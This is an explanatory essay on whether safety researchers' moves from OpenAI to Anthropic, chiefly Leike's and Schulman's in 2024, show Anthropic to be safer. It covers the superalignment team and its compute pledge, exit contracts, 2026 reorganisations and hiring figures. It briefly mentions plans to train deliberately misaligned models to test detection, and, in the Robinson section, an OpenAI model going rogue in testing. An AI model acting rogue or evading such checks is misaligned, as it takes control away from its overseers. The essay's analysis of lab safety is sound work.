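# What safety researchers' moves from OpenAI to Anthropic show about which lab is safer

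## The two moves and how they were read

Two senior researchers left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic in 2024, Jan Leike in May and John Schulman in August. Both had worked in alignment, research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Many people concluded from the two moves that Anthropic was the safer company. Others attributed the moves to a dispute about management or a change of career, and thought they showed little about Anthropic.

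### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well for humanity. AGI means AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, wrote that the founders later decided they needed far more capital for supercomputers than they had raised as a non-profit, so they proposed a for-profit structure to get it. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reprinted Brockman's post in *OpenAI: Exodus*.

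A group of OpenAI staff left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive. His sister and co-founder Daniela had led safety and policy at OpenAI for much of 2020. The Decoder described the founders as a breakaway group that objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019. Dario Amodei gave a slightly different account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He recalled that he and his colleagues had measured how AI systems improved with more computation and data, and had come to expect a very important technology that would be hard to control. He said of OpenAI that "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously".

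He was blunter in an interview reported by Business Today (2026), asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust. Daniela Amodei said in a talk recorded by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders "were running towards something versus running away from something". The accounts are compatible, but they mix a complaint about OpenAI with a wish to build something else. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of each there was, and the same is true for Leike and Schulman.

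Anthropic has also used this history to promote itself. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that the company "has long pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded" lab. Anthropic (2026) calls itself a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and it filed in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. Its reputation for safety is now valuable to investors as well as recruits, which is a reason to ask how much of that reputation the 2024 moves can support.

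### Leike, Schulman and the superalignment team

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Leike, the company's head of alignment, was to run it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Their task was to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than humans. Developers then aligned models largely by having people judge the models' answers and training on those judgements. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this method would fail for much smarter systems, where alignment matters most, because people would not be able to judge those systems' work reliably.

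Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and then give it large amounts of computing power to do much of the remaining work. To make sure that first system was aligned, they meant to use AI to help people evaluate other AI ("scalable oversight") and to study how models apply what they have learned to tasks that nobody can supervise. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over the four years.

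Leike was a safety researcher, someone whose main job is alignment, risk testing or related safeguards. He had spent about three years at OpenAI, where his earlier team had produced InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback.

The other move is a clear case of a safety researcher changing labs, but Schulman's is mixed because he worked on both products and safety. He joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, straight from a doctorate at Berkeley, and played a key part in building ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024), he co-led post-training, which refines a new model before it goes into products, and also oversaw safety work as head of alignment science. When he left, Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism that "another AI safety scientist" had gone. Three months earlier, however, Mowshowitz had named him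 among the prominent people still at OpenAI who lacked "obvious 'safety branding'" and whose main work seemed to lie elsewhere.

### May to August 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Sutskever was among those behind the decision. Altman returned within days after pressure from investors and staff, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Sutskever and Leike both announced that they were leaving (Samuel, 2024, *I lost trust*, Vox). Sutskever wrote warmly of the company and said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote only "I resigned." He explained his decision in a long public thread on 17 May. News came the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it, and would fold its work into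 the company's wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

Leike announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic. OpenAI set up a new safety committee the same day, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) noted. Altman and Schulman both sat on it.

Schulman's announcement followed on the evening of Monday 5 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Fortune (2025) later recalled him saying that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. Sutskever started his own firm, Safe Superintelligence, instead of joining an existing lab.

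### How people read the moves

The reading most favourable to Anthropic came two days after Leike named his new employer. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, called Anthropic the "main beneficiary" of researchers' worries about safety at OpenAI. She observed that Leike's new job sounded "almost identical" to his old one. Much of her argument depends on this similarity, because someone who changes employers to do the same work probably moved because of the employer. She inferred that a company's safety record might be starting to matter in the competition for talent, alongside pay and access to chips.

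This is a fair inference, but the similarity of the jobs does not show which difference between the employers mattered. It could have been safety culture (how far a company's habits and priorities put avoiding harm ahead of speed and sales), computing power for his own team, colleagues, or simply not working for Altman. The description "main beneficiary" also rested on few people. The only leavers Lazzaro named as having gone to Anthropic were Leike and its founders, who left more than three years before him.

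Most commentary that spring was about OpenAI alone. Before Leike had said where he was going, Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months. Leike had put the superalignment team at about twenty people. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, accusing them of leaking, so not all seven resigned. Lawfare published a commentary that discussed the exits alongside the boardroom fight of November 2023. It acknowledged that the fight could have been seen as ordinary corporate politics, but pointed out that safety staff were now also saying they had lost trust in the leadership. An argument like this can lower a reader's opinion of OpenAI a good deal without changing their opinion of Anthropic.

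Arthur Breitman, whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, was more careful. He thought the default explanation for such exits was that culture and priorities had shifted and safety teams had then failed to get staff or chips. He saw no sign in the exits that OpenAI was about to release something catastrophic. He had "low confidence" that this was correct but high confidence that it was close to the best guess an outsider could make. In a thread that appeared after Breitman wrote, Leike complained about computing power, which supported Breitman's explanation on at least one point.

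Commentators read Schulman's move in August differently. Brockman announced a sabbatical within hours of Schulman's post, and news had also come out that Peter Deng, a product executive, was leaving. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) treated Schulman's move as part of a general loss of senior people that had left three of eleven founders in place, and reported speculation that Altman was the cause. Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic quoted by Futurism, argued that people would hardly leave a company that was close to AGI, so OpenAI was probably not close. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, suggested that OpenAI's research culture might be declining, with the "visionaries" going to Anthropic, Sutskever's firm or elsewhere. On that account, people join Anthropic because it is an exciting place to do research, and a careless lab could attract them for the same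 reason. Gwern also allowed that OpenAI might be doing fine without the people who left.

### From a change of employer to a verdict on safety

To get from "Leike moved to Anthropic" to "Anthropic is safer", a reader has to accept three claims:

1. Leike left because OpenAI was weak on safety.
2. He chose Anthropic because he thought it was stronger on safety.
3. He was right about both companies.

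The claims need separate support, and some have more than others. Leike's own words support the claim about why he left. When he announced his new job, he said he was excited to "continue the superalignment mission" and listed the topics his team would research, but he did not compare the two companies' conduct. He was better placed to judge OpenAI, where he had worked for three years, than Anthropic, which he knew only from the outside when he made his choice. The argument is harder to make for Schulman, because he denied that he left over poor support for alignment.

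The argument depends on all three claims, so it is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the claim about leaving is 80 percent likely, the claim about choosing Anthropic is 80 percent likely if the first is true, and the claim about Leike's judgement is 80 percent likely if both are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Even if one of the claims is false, Anthropic might still be the safer company for reasons unrelated to Leike.

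### What "safer" can mean

People who argued about the moves often meant different things by "safer". One meaning is that a lab gives its safety researchers more support, in the form of computing power, colleagues and managers who listen to them. Researchers know from daily experience how much support they get, so their moves are better evidence about this than about anything else.

Another is careful conduct by the company as a whole, such as testing models thoroughly, securing them against theft and holding back a release when in doubt. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. He also said it was the first lab to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. A company can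 fund long-term alignment research generously and still rush its products out, and the reverse is also possible.

The most important sense of "safer" is a lower chance of catastrophe, and a job change reveals the least about it. That chance depends on whether a lab's safety methods work, how capable its models become and how its rivals respond. A careful lab that builds excellent models may push less careful ones to hurry. Safety research also spreads between labs. OpenAI promised in 2023 to share the superalignment team's results and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of its work, and Amodei says Anthropic published its research on the inner workings of models so that others could use it. If Leike's research succeeds and Anthropic publishes it, OpenAI's models may become safer too. His move could then do some good for the world without much widening the safety gap between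 the two labs.

These are all comparisons, and a company can be safer than another and still be dangerous. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years there. He wrote, "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and added that the world was not ready either (The Verge, *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI*, 2024). Frontier labs are the companies building the most capable models, so his statement included Anthropic. Someone who agrees with Brundage can still leave OpenAI for Anthropic without contradiction, because they only need to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, not believe that it is safe enough.

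## What the leavers said about OpenAI, and whether it held up

Leike posted his thread the day after his last day at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reprinted all of it. Leike said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. But he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities", and they eventually reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attack, superalignment and effects on society. He said that in recent months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning access to the chips that train and run models. His best-known complaint was that safety culture had come second to products for years.

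He also praised his colleagues, called resigning one of the hardest things he had ever done, and told the people who stayed that they could change the culture. Mowshowitz pointed out that he never mentioned Altman. He did not mention Anthropic either. If the whole thread is true, OpenAI fell short of what its head of alignment wanted, but the thread does not show whether any competitor came closer.

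Much of the thread is judgement. No outsider could verify in 2024 whether OpenAI was preparing too little for models that did not exist yet. The complaint about compute is easier to test because OpenAI had published a number.

### The 20 percent pledge

The pledge covered only a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In a comment Mowshowitz collected, Zack Stein-Perlman was confused that people thought this was a big commitment when compute use was growing exponentially. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

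Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the superalignment team never received anything close to the promised amount. About six people who knew the team's work told him that it got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

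According to Tech Brew's later summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Whether this broke the promise depends on the schedule, which OpenAI never specified. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure matches the slowest of these schedules, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken a four-year promise after ten months, although by then it had dissolved the team that would have used the rest of the compute. Other teams could still have used it on the same problem, and Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20 percent to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise is looser than the original,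 because routine safety work on current products would count towards it.

Leike's complaint about compute is the best supported part of his thread. Kahn's anonymous sources were close to the team and may have had the same grievances, but they agreed on a specific claim that OpenAI could have rebutted with a single number. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began, which affects what the shortage shows about OpenAI's culture. Five said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work afterwards, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. On this account, the team suffered partly because Sutskever had lost a power struggle. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start, which would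 suggest that OpenAI's leaders had never given the work the priority they advertised.

### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. He and Brockman then thanked Leike in a longer joint response and wrote that safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and world-class security. Kahn took the response to mean that they would put much more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on theoretical approaches to more powerful future ones. They gave no figure for the superalignment team's compute.

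Mowshowitz thought the response seemed "to say exactly nothing new". But it partly confirms Leike's first complaint, because it shows that he and the company's leaders disagreed about where the effort should go. The leaders' position is defensible, since researchers can run experiments on a model they already have and may well learn things that theory alone would not have told them. However, such experiments do not answer the concern behind the superalignment team, that existing methods would fail on much smarter systems. Someone who shares Altman's and Brockman's view could accept Leike's account of the disagreement without thinking OpenAI careless.

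Altman was more candid with the New Yorker, telling it, according to Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He promised only that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". His remarks fit Leike's description of a long disagreement with the leadership better than they fit the 2024 joint response.

### Contracts that discouraged criticism

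Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity (shares or similar stakes given as pay) or both. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, broke the promise or even admitted that the agreement existed could lose vested equity, which they were already entitled to keep.

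After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision on vested equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was rewriting its exit papers. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature made his claim harder to believe, though executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. Before the end of the month, OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the agreements.

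Terms like these make friendly farewells almost useless as evidence. Suppose 90 percent of satisfied leavers write a warm farewell, and 30 percent of dissatisfied leavers do so out of courtesy. A satisfied leaver is then three times as likely as a dissatisfied one to write a warm farewell. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Now suppose the threat to equity raises the second figure to 75 percent. The ratio falls to 1.2, so a warm farewell is barely evidence of satisfaction. Silence becomes hard to interpret too. William Saunders, who resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when people asked him why.

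Criticism, on the other hand, becomes more informative, because the critic may have to give up equity to voice it. The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and gave up equity that he put at 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Few people would give up that much to voice a complaint they did not believe, so this is good evidence that he was sincere. He could still be wrong about how OpenAI would behave. He also remained bound by a confidentiality agreement, so he could not disclose all his reasons.

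Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote there in mid-2024 that the company had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had put such terms into severance agreements by default, and into some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had started removing them in June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

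By that account Anthropic's terms were milder, since nobody risked losing pay they had already earned. But Anthropic began to change them only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal. By May 2024, contracts had therefore reduced the number of complaints from former employees of both companies, probably more at OpenAI. Complaints about OpenAI had surfaced despite its harsher terms, which counts against it. The near absence of complaints about Anthropic was weaker evidence in its favour than it looked, and statements by people who left Anthropic later are more useful.

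### Schulman's and Sutskever's kinder words

Schulman contradicted Leike on whether OpenAI supported alignment research. In August 2024 he wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research", and added that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He called his decision to leave a personal one about how he wanted to spend the next phase of his career.

Schulman may have meant what he said. OpenAI had already dropped its threat to former employees' equity, so he had less to fear from criticizing the company than someone who left in April. Politeness required only thanks and good wishes, but he also raised the most damaging explanation for his exit, a lack of support for alignment research, and denied it. As head of alignment science, he knew how much support the work was getting.

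There are also reasons to doubt Schulman's account. He was leaving friends behind after nearly nine years, and he probably still had a financial stake in OpenAI's success. He also knew how the press had covered Leike's departure, and that reporters would treat a second move to Anthropic as confirmation of Leike's criticisms unless he said otherwise. A founder might well describe such a departure as favorably as he could without telling an outright lie.

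Schulman's and Leike's statements can be reconciled, because "alignment research" covers both training current models to behave well and studying how to control much more capable ones. Schulman's background was in training current models, which also improves products, and Altman and Brockman had said in May that they wanted more work on models in development. Leike's team studied the control of more capable models, and it was short of resources. Timing may also have mattered, since the bad publicity in May gave OpenAI's leaders good reason to be generous to whoever ran alignment next.

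Schulman seems more likely than not to have been sincere, at least about the support he himself received. That is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. Even if he was only being polite, readers can't treat his statement as a complaint, because a founder with no complaint would have written much the same thing. People who cite both moves as testimony against OpenAI therefore have such testimony from only one of the two researchers.

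Sutskever's farewell deserves less weight than Schulman's. He declared his confidence in OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Murati before the company had withdrawn its exit terms. Lukas Gloor, another commentator in Mowshowitz's collection, thought Sutskever had either given in to pressure or was not particularly worried and had left mainly for his new project. The New Yorker later obtained memos that Sutskever had compiled while at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, one of them opens with a list of patterns in Altman's behaviour, and the first item is "Lying". Sutskever may have changed his mind, and he said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. But he expressed full confidence in Altman after privately accusing him of dishonesty, which is a good reason not to judge OpenAI by what people say when they leave.

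### Complaints in 2026

Complaints like Leike's continued after the boardroom fight had receded, which suggests that he was describing more than its aftermath. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI also kept reorganising its safety staff. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, apparently a successor to superalignment, according to Gizmodo. The team's former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

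A few days after Achiam resigned, OpenAI merged the leadership of its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and held the post since 2024 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took on a new role as vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would now report to her. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems.

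Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This argument has some force, because safety staff who see a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except delay it, while colleagues inside the research group can change how it is built. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took a similar defence seriously when OpenAI moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research arm in 2024, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The danger is that an executive responsible for producing new models also has authority over the people who may need to stop one.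 Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut back safety procedures to release products faster, and Heidecke's exit isn't evidence of that either. We can't tell from an organisation chart which effect will be stronger, and it matters that Glaese came from alignment.

Chen, a member of OpenAI's own management, also told Wired that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that these changes had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate.

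Three months later, David Robinson made the same pace his main complaint. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI relied on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He thought this had become too dangerous. He called for safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026) and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He described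 his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

Robinson's testimony adds to Leike's because he saw OpenAI from a different position. He did a different job, left more than two years later, and complained about launches rather than research budgets. He was also at OpenAI throughout the events of May 2024 and chose to stay. Both men still concluded that the company put speed ahead of care, which makes it less likely that Leike was merely bitter about losing an argument over chips. However, both belong to the small group who resigned and went public, and safety staff who were content with OpenAI had little reason to write publicly about it.

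OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. There is some evidence that OpenAI does hold models back. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, it shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision shows some regard for safety, but it does not refute Robinson's criticism that OpenAI reached such decisions in a rush and found too many of its problems late. He also wrote that AI companies in general were not being "nearly careful enough", so his essay, like Leike's thread, is not direct evidence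 that Anthropic was doing better.

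## What choosing Anthropic shows, for one person and for many

Leike publicly criticized only OpenAI, but he implicitly compared the two companies when he chose to work for Anthropic. Economists call this revealed preference, meaning what people's choices, rather than their words, show about what they value. His choice is useful evidence because a company can more easily use an exit contract to secure silence or a polite farewell than to control where someone works next.

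### Why Leike's choice is informative

Leike had led alignment research at one of the main labs for three years, so he knew the field well. Lazzaro reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers were getting pay packages as high as $10 million, so Leike could almost certainly have found work elsewhere too.

The best reason to take Leike's choice seriously is that his work hardly changed. OpenAI's superalignment team had already worked on all three of his new team's topics: scalable oversight, automated alignment research and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. He therefore probably moved because of some difference between the companies.

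### Other reasons to join Anthropic

That difference may have been computing power, since a researcher whose team has struggled to get chips is likely to consider an employer that promises more. Anthropic could have offered more chips and still been careless about releasing products.

A wish to rejoin former colleagues explains Leike's move less well than Schulman's. Leike joined OpenAI at about the time Anthropic's founders were leaving, so he had little chance to work with them there. Schulman had been at OpenAI with them for years, and when Schulman moved in August 2024, Leike was at Anthropic too.

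Some people may have chosen Anthropic because they liked it as a place to do research, which they could have done even if it weren't careful about safety. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, attributed the company's success in hiring to autonomy for researchers, flexible working and a lack of pressure to become a manager. It also suggested that engineers like to work on products they use themselves, and many were using Claude.

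Researchers could have had financial reasons to choose either company in 2024. Shares in a younger company have more room to grow, but OpenAI paid heavily to keep people. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn over $10 million a year, and the company had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to stop staff joining Sutskever's firm. The financial case for Anthropic has probably become stronger since then. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former DeepMind staff said colleagues were leaving partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock market listings. A move to Anthropic in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about safety than the same move in 2024.

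Also, only a handful of companies let researchers study the most capable models from the inside, with enough chips for large experiments. Once Leike had ruled out OpenAI, he could have picked Anthropic as the best of the rest while thinking that all of them were too careless.

Finally, Leike knew Anthropic only from the outside and had not seen how it behaved when safety conflicted with a launch. His move is good evidence that he had become dissatisfied with OpenAI and weaker evidence about Anthropic.

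### Joining without endorsing

Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic in much more detail than Leike or Schulman. He wrote about the risks of advanced AI for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and left in 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

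He joined anyway because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere. He tentatively believed that Anthropic did more good than harm, but his decision did not depend on that. He argued that a person can rightly work at an organisation that is harmful overall if their own work there does good. He thought some safety researchers he knew were right to work at places he considered much worse than Anthropic.

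Carlsmith wrote that there "is in fact some signal" in his choice, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He also admitted that he could not judge from outside whether Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety before profit, a common criticism. He planned to form a view once he had seen the culture up close.

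Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but its criticisms are so severe that the staff can hardly have softened it much. He never worked at OpenAI, so his reasons may differ from Leike's. Still, his post shows that a well-informed person can join Anthropic while believing the company might help cause a catastrophe.

### How far one move should change an opinion

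The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic is meaningfully safer than OpenAI, and that a researcher like Leike has a 60 percent chance of moving there if it is safer and a 40 percent chance if it is not, because colleagues, money or chips might attract him anyway. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. If he moves, the reader multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio and gets 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent.

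A second move of the same strength raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. A colleague who moves partly because the first researcher did adds much less evidence. If the likelihood ratio for the colleague's move is 1.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.65, and the probability is about 62 percent. Schulman's move probably falls between these cases. He had his own knowledge of OpenAI and ties to Anthropic's founders, but he also knew that Leike had gone there.

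The same arithmetic applies to people who do not move. With these numbers, a researcher's decision to stay at OpenAI after considering Anthropic has a ratio of 40 to 60, which exactly cancels one move. Staying is weaker evidence if few people would move in either case. For example, if the chances of moving are 6 percent and 4 percent, the ratio for a move is still 1.5, but the ratio for staying is 94 to 96, or about 0.98, so it takes about nineteen independent stayers to cancel one mover. Newspapers rarely report that someone has stayed in a job, so the cases readers see are not typical of all cases, a distortion called a selection effect.

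### Who left and where they went

The best-known count of safety staff leaving OpenAI came from Kokotajlo, the former employee who gave up his equity. He estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He counted only people working on the long-term risks of very powerful systems, which excluded many who worked on the safety of current products.

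Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. If he was right, they are better evidence against OpenAI than a walkout by one group of friends would have been. But he was a critic giving a rough number, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

His count also does not show how many people chose Anthropic. Goldman named ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. She did not say where the other seven went (Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov). From her list alone, anywhere from two to nine of the ten could have gone to Anthropic.

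Other people left OpenAI without joining Anthropic, and their exits may count against OpenAI without showing support for Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Saunders became outside critics. In August 2024 they wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's objections to it did "not seem in good faith". Murati, who was not a safety researcher, left to found a start-up and had hired about 20 people from OpenAI by the time she announced it in February 2025, according to Nolan.

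Decisions to stay at OpenAI are also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo said that some people had joined other teams where they could continue similar work, which suggests that OpenAI had not abandoned that work. He also warned that a company's incentives and majority opinion shape what its staff consider reasonable, so they tend to conclude that their own company should win the race to AGI. That would make it less reassuring that staff are content at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff face the same pressure.

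Counts of people who left should also exclude those OpenAI dismissed, such as the two it accused of leaking, because a dismissal does not show what the employee would have chosen. It can still be evidence about the company, for instance if managers punished someone for raising a safety concern. Counting reorganisations causes a similar problem. Stan placed Heidecke's exit in July 2026 in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams, which mixed employees' choices with management's.

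### The alignment team of 2020

A 2022 exchange on an online forum showed how much these counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. One participant pointed out that OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members when Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020. By 2022, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. This seems to contradict the usual story that OpenAI's safety researchers left to found a safer company.

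Others replied that the count was accurate but misleading, because it left out the most senior people, including both Amodeis. Dario had built and led safety teams before his promotion. Chris Olah, who ran a separate team that studied how models work internally, also went to Anthropic, as did several engineers and policy staff who cared about safety. The alignment team's leader also left OpenAI, but not for Anthropic. The participant who gave the count then added a note that it was not a complete picture of the split.

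The reply is persuasive about Anthropic's founding, since a vice president leaving over safety is stronger evidence than a junior researcher staying. But the original count still matters, because none of the seven people who worked full-time on alignment followed the Amodeis in the first year and a half, though they had the same opportunity. Loyalty to Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, explains that pattern about as well as a difference in safety does.

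### Eight engineers to one

The most widely quoted statistic is about engineers, a larger group than safety researchers. SignalFire found that they were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. It also found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI.

SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update. The ratio covers engineers in general, most of whom build models and products, and SignalFire did not report a separate figure for safety researchers. Its method note describes no adjustment for company size, which could change the ratio a lot. Suppose OpenAI had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic had 1,000, and that 80 moved to Anthropic while 10 moved to OpenAI. The raw ratio would be 8 to 1. But 2.7 percent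 of OpenAI's engineers would have moved, compared with 1 percent of Anthropic's, so the ratio per engineer would be only 2.7 to 1. If SignalFire already calculated its ratio per engineer, it needs no correction.

In the same report, the ratio of engineers leaving DeepMind for Anthropic to those moving the other way was even higher, nearly 11 to 1, although DeepMind had no public revolt like OpenAI's. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff. If Anthropic attracted engineers from DeepMind at that rate, much of its gain from OpenAI probably had little to do with OpenAI's safety record.

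Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) added that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because the companies had few employees and short histories. SignalFire (2026) did not update the 8-to-1 figure.

The closest newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7. These figures count all arrivals and departures, so they do not measure movement between the two labs.

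They also partly reflect growth. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by about 97 percent. If each company lost the equivalent of 10 percent of its starting staff in a year, those growth rates alone would produce about 16 hires per departure at Anthropic and 11 at OpenAI. The actual gap is wider, so Anthropic is probably better at keeping its staff. They may stay because they trust its approach to safety, or because they are waiting for their shares to become valuable.

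### Moves in both directions in 2026

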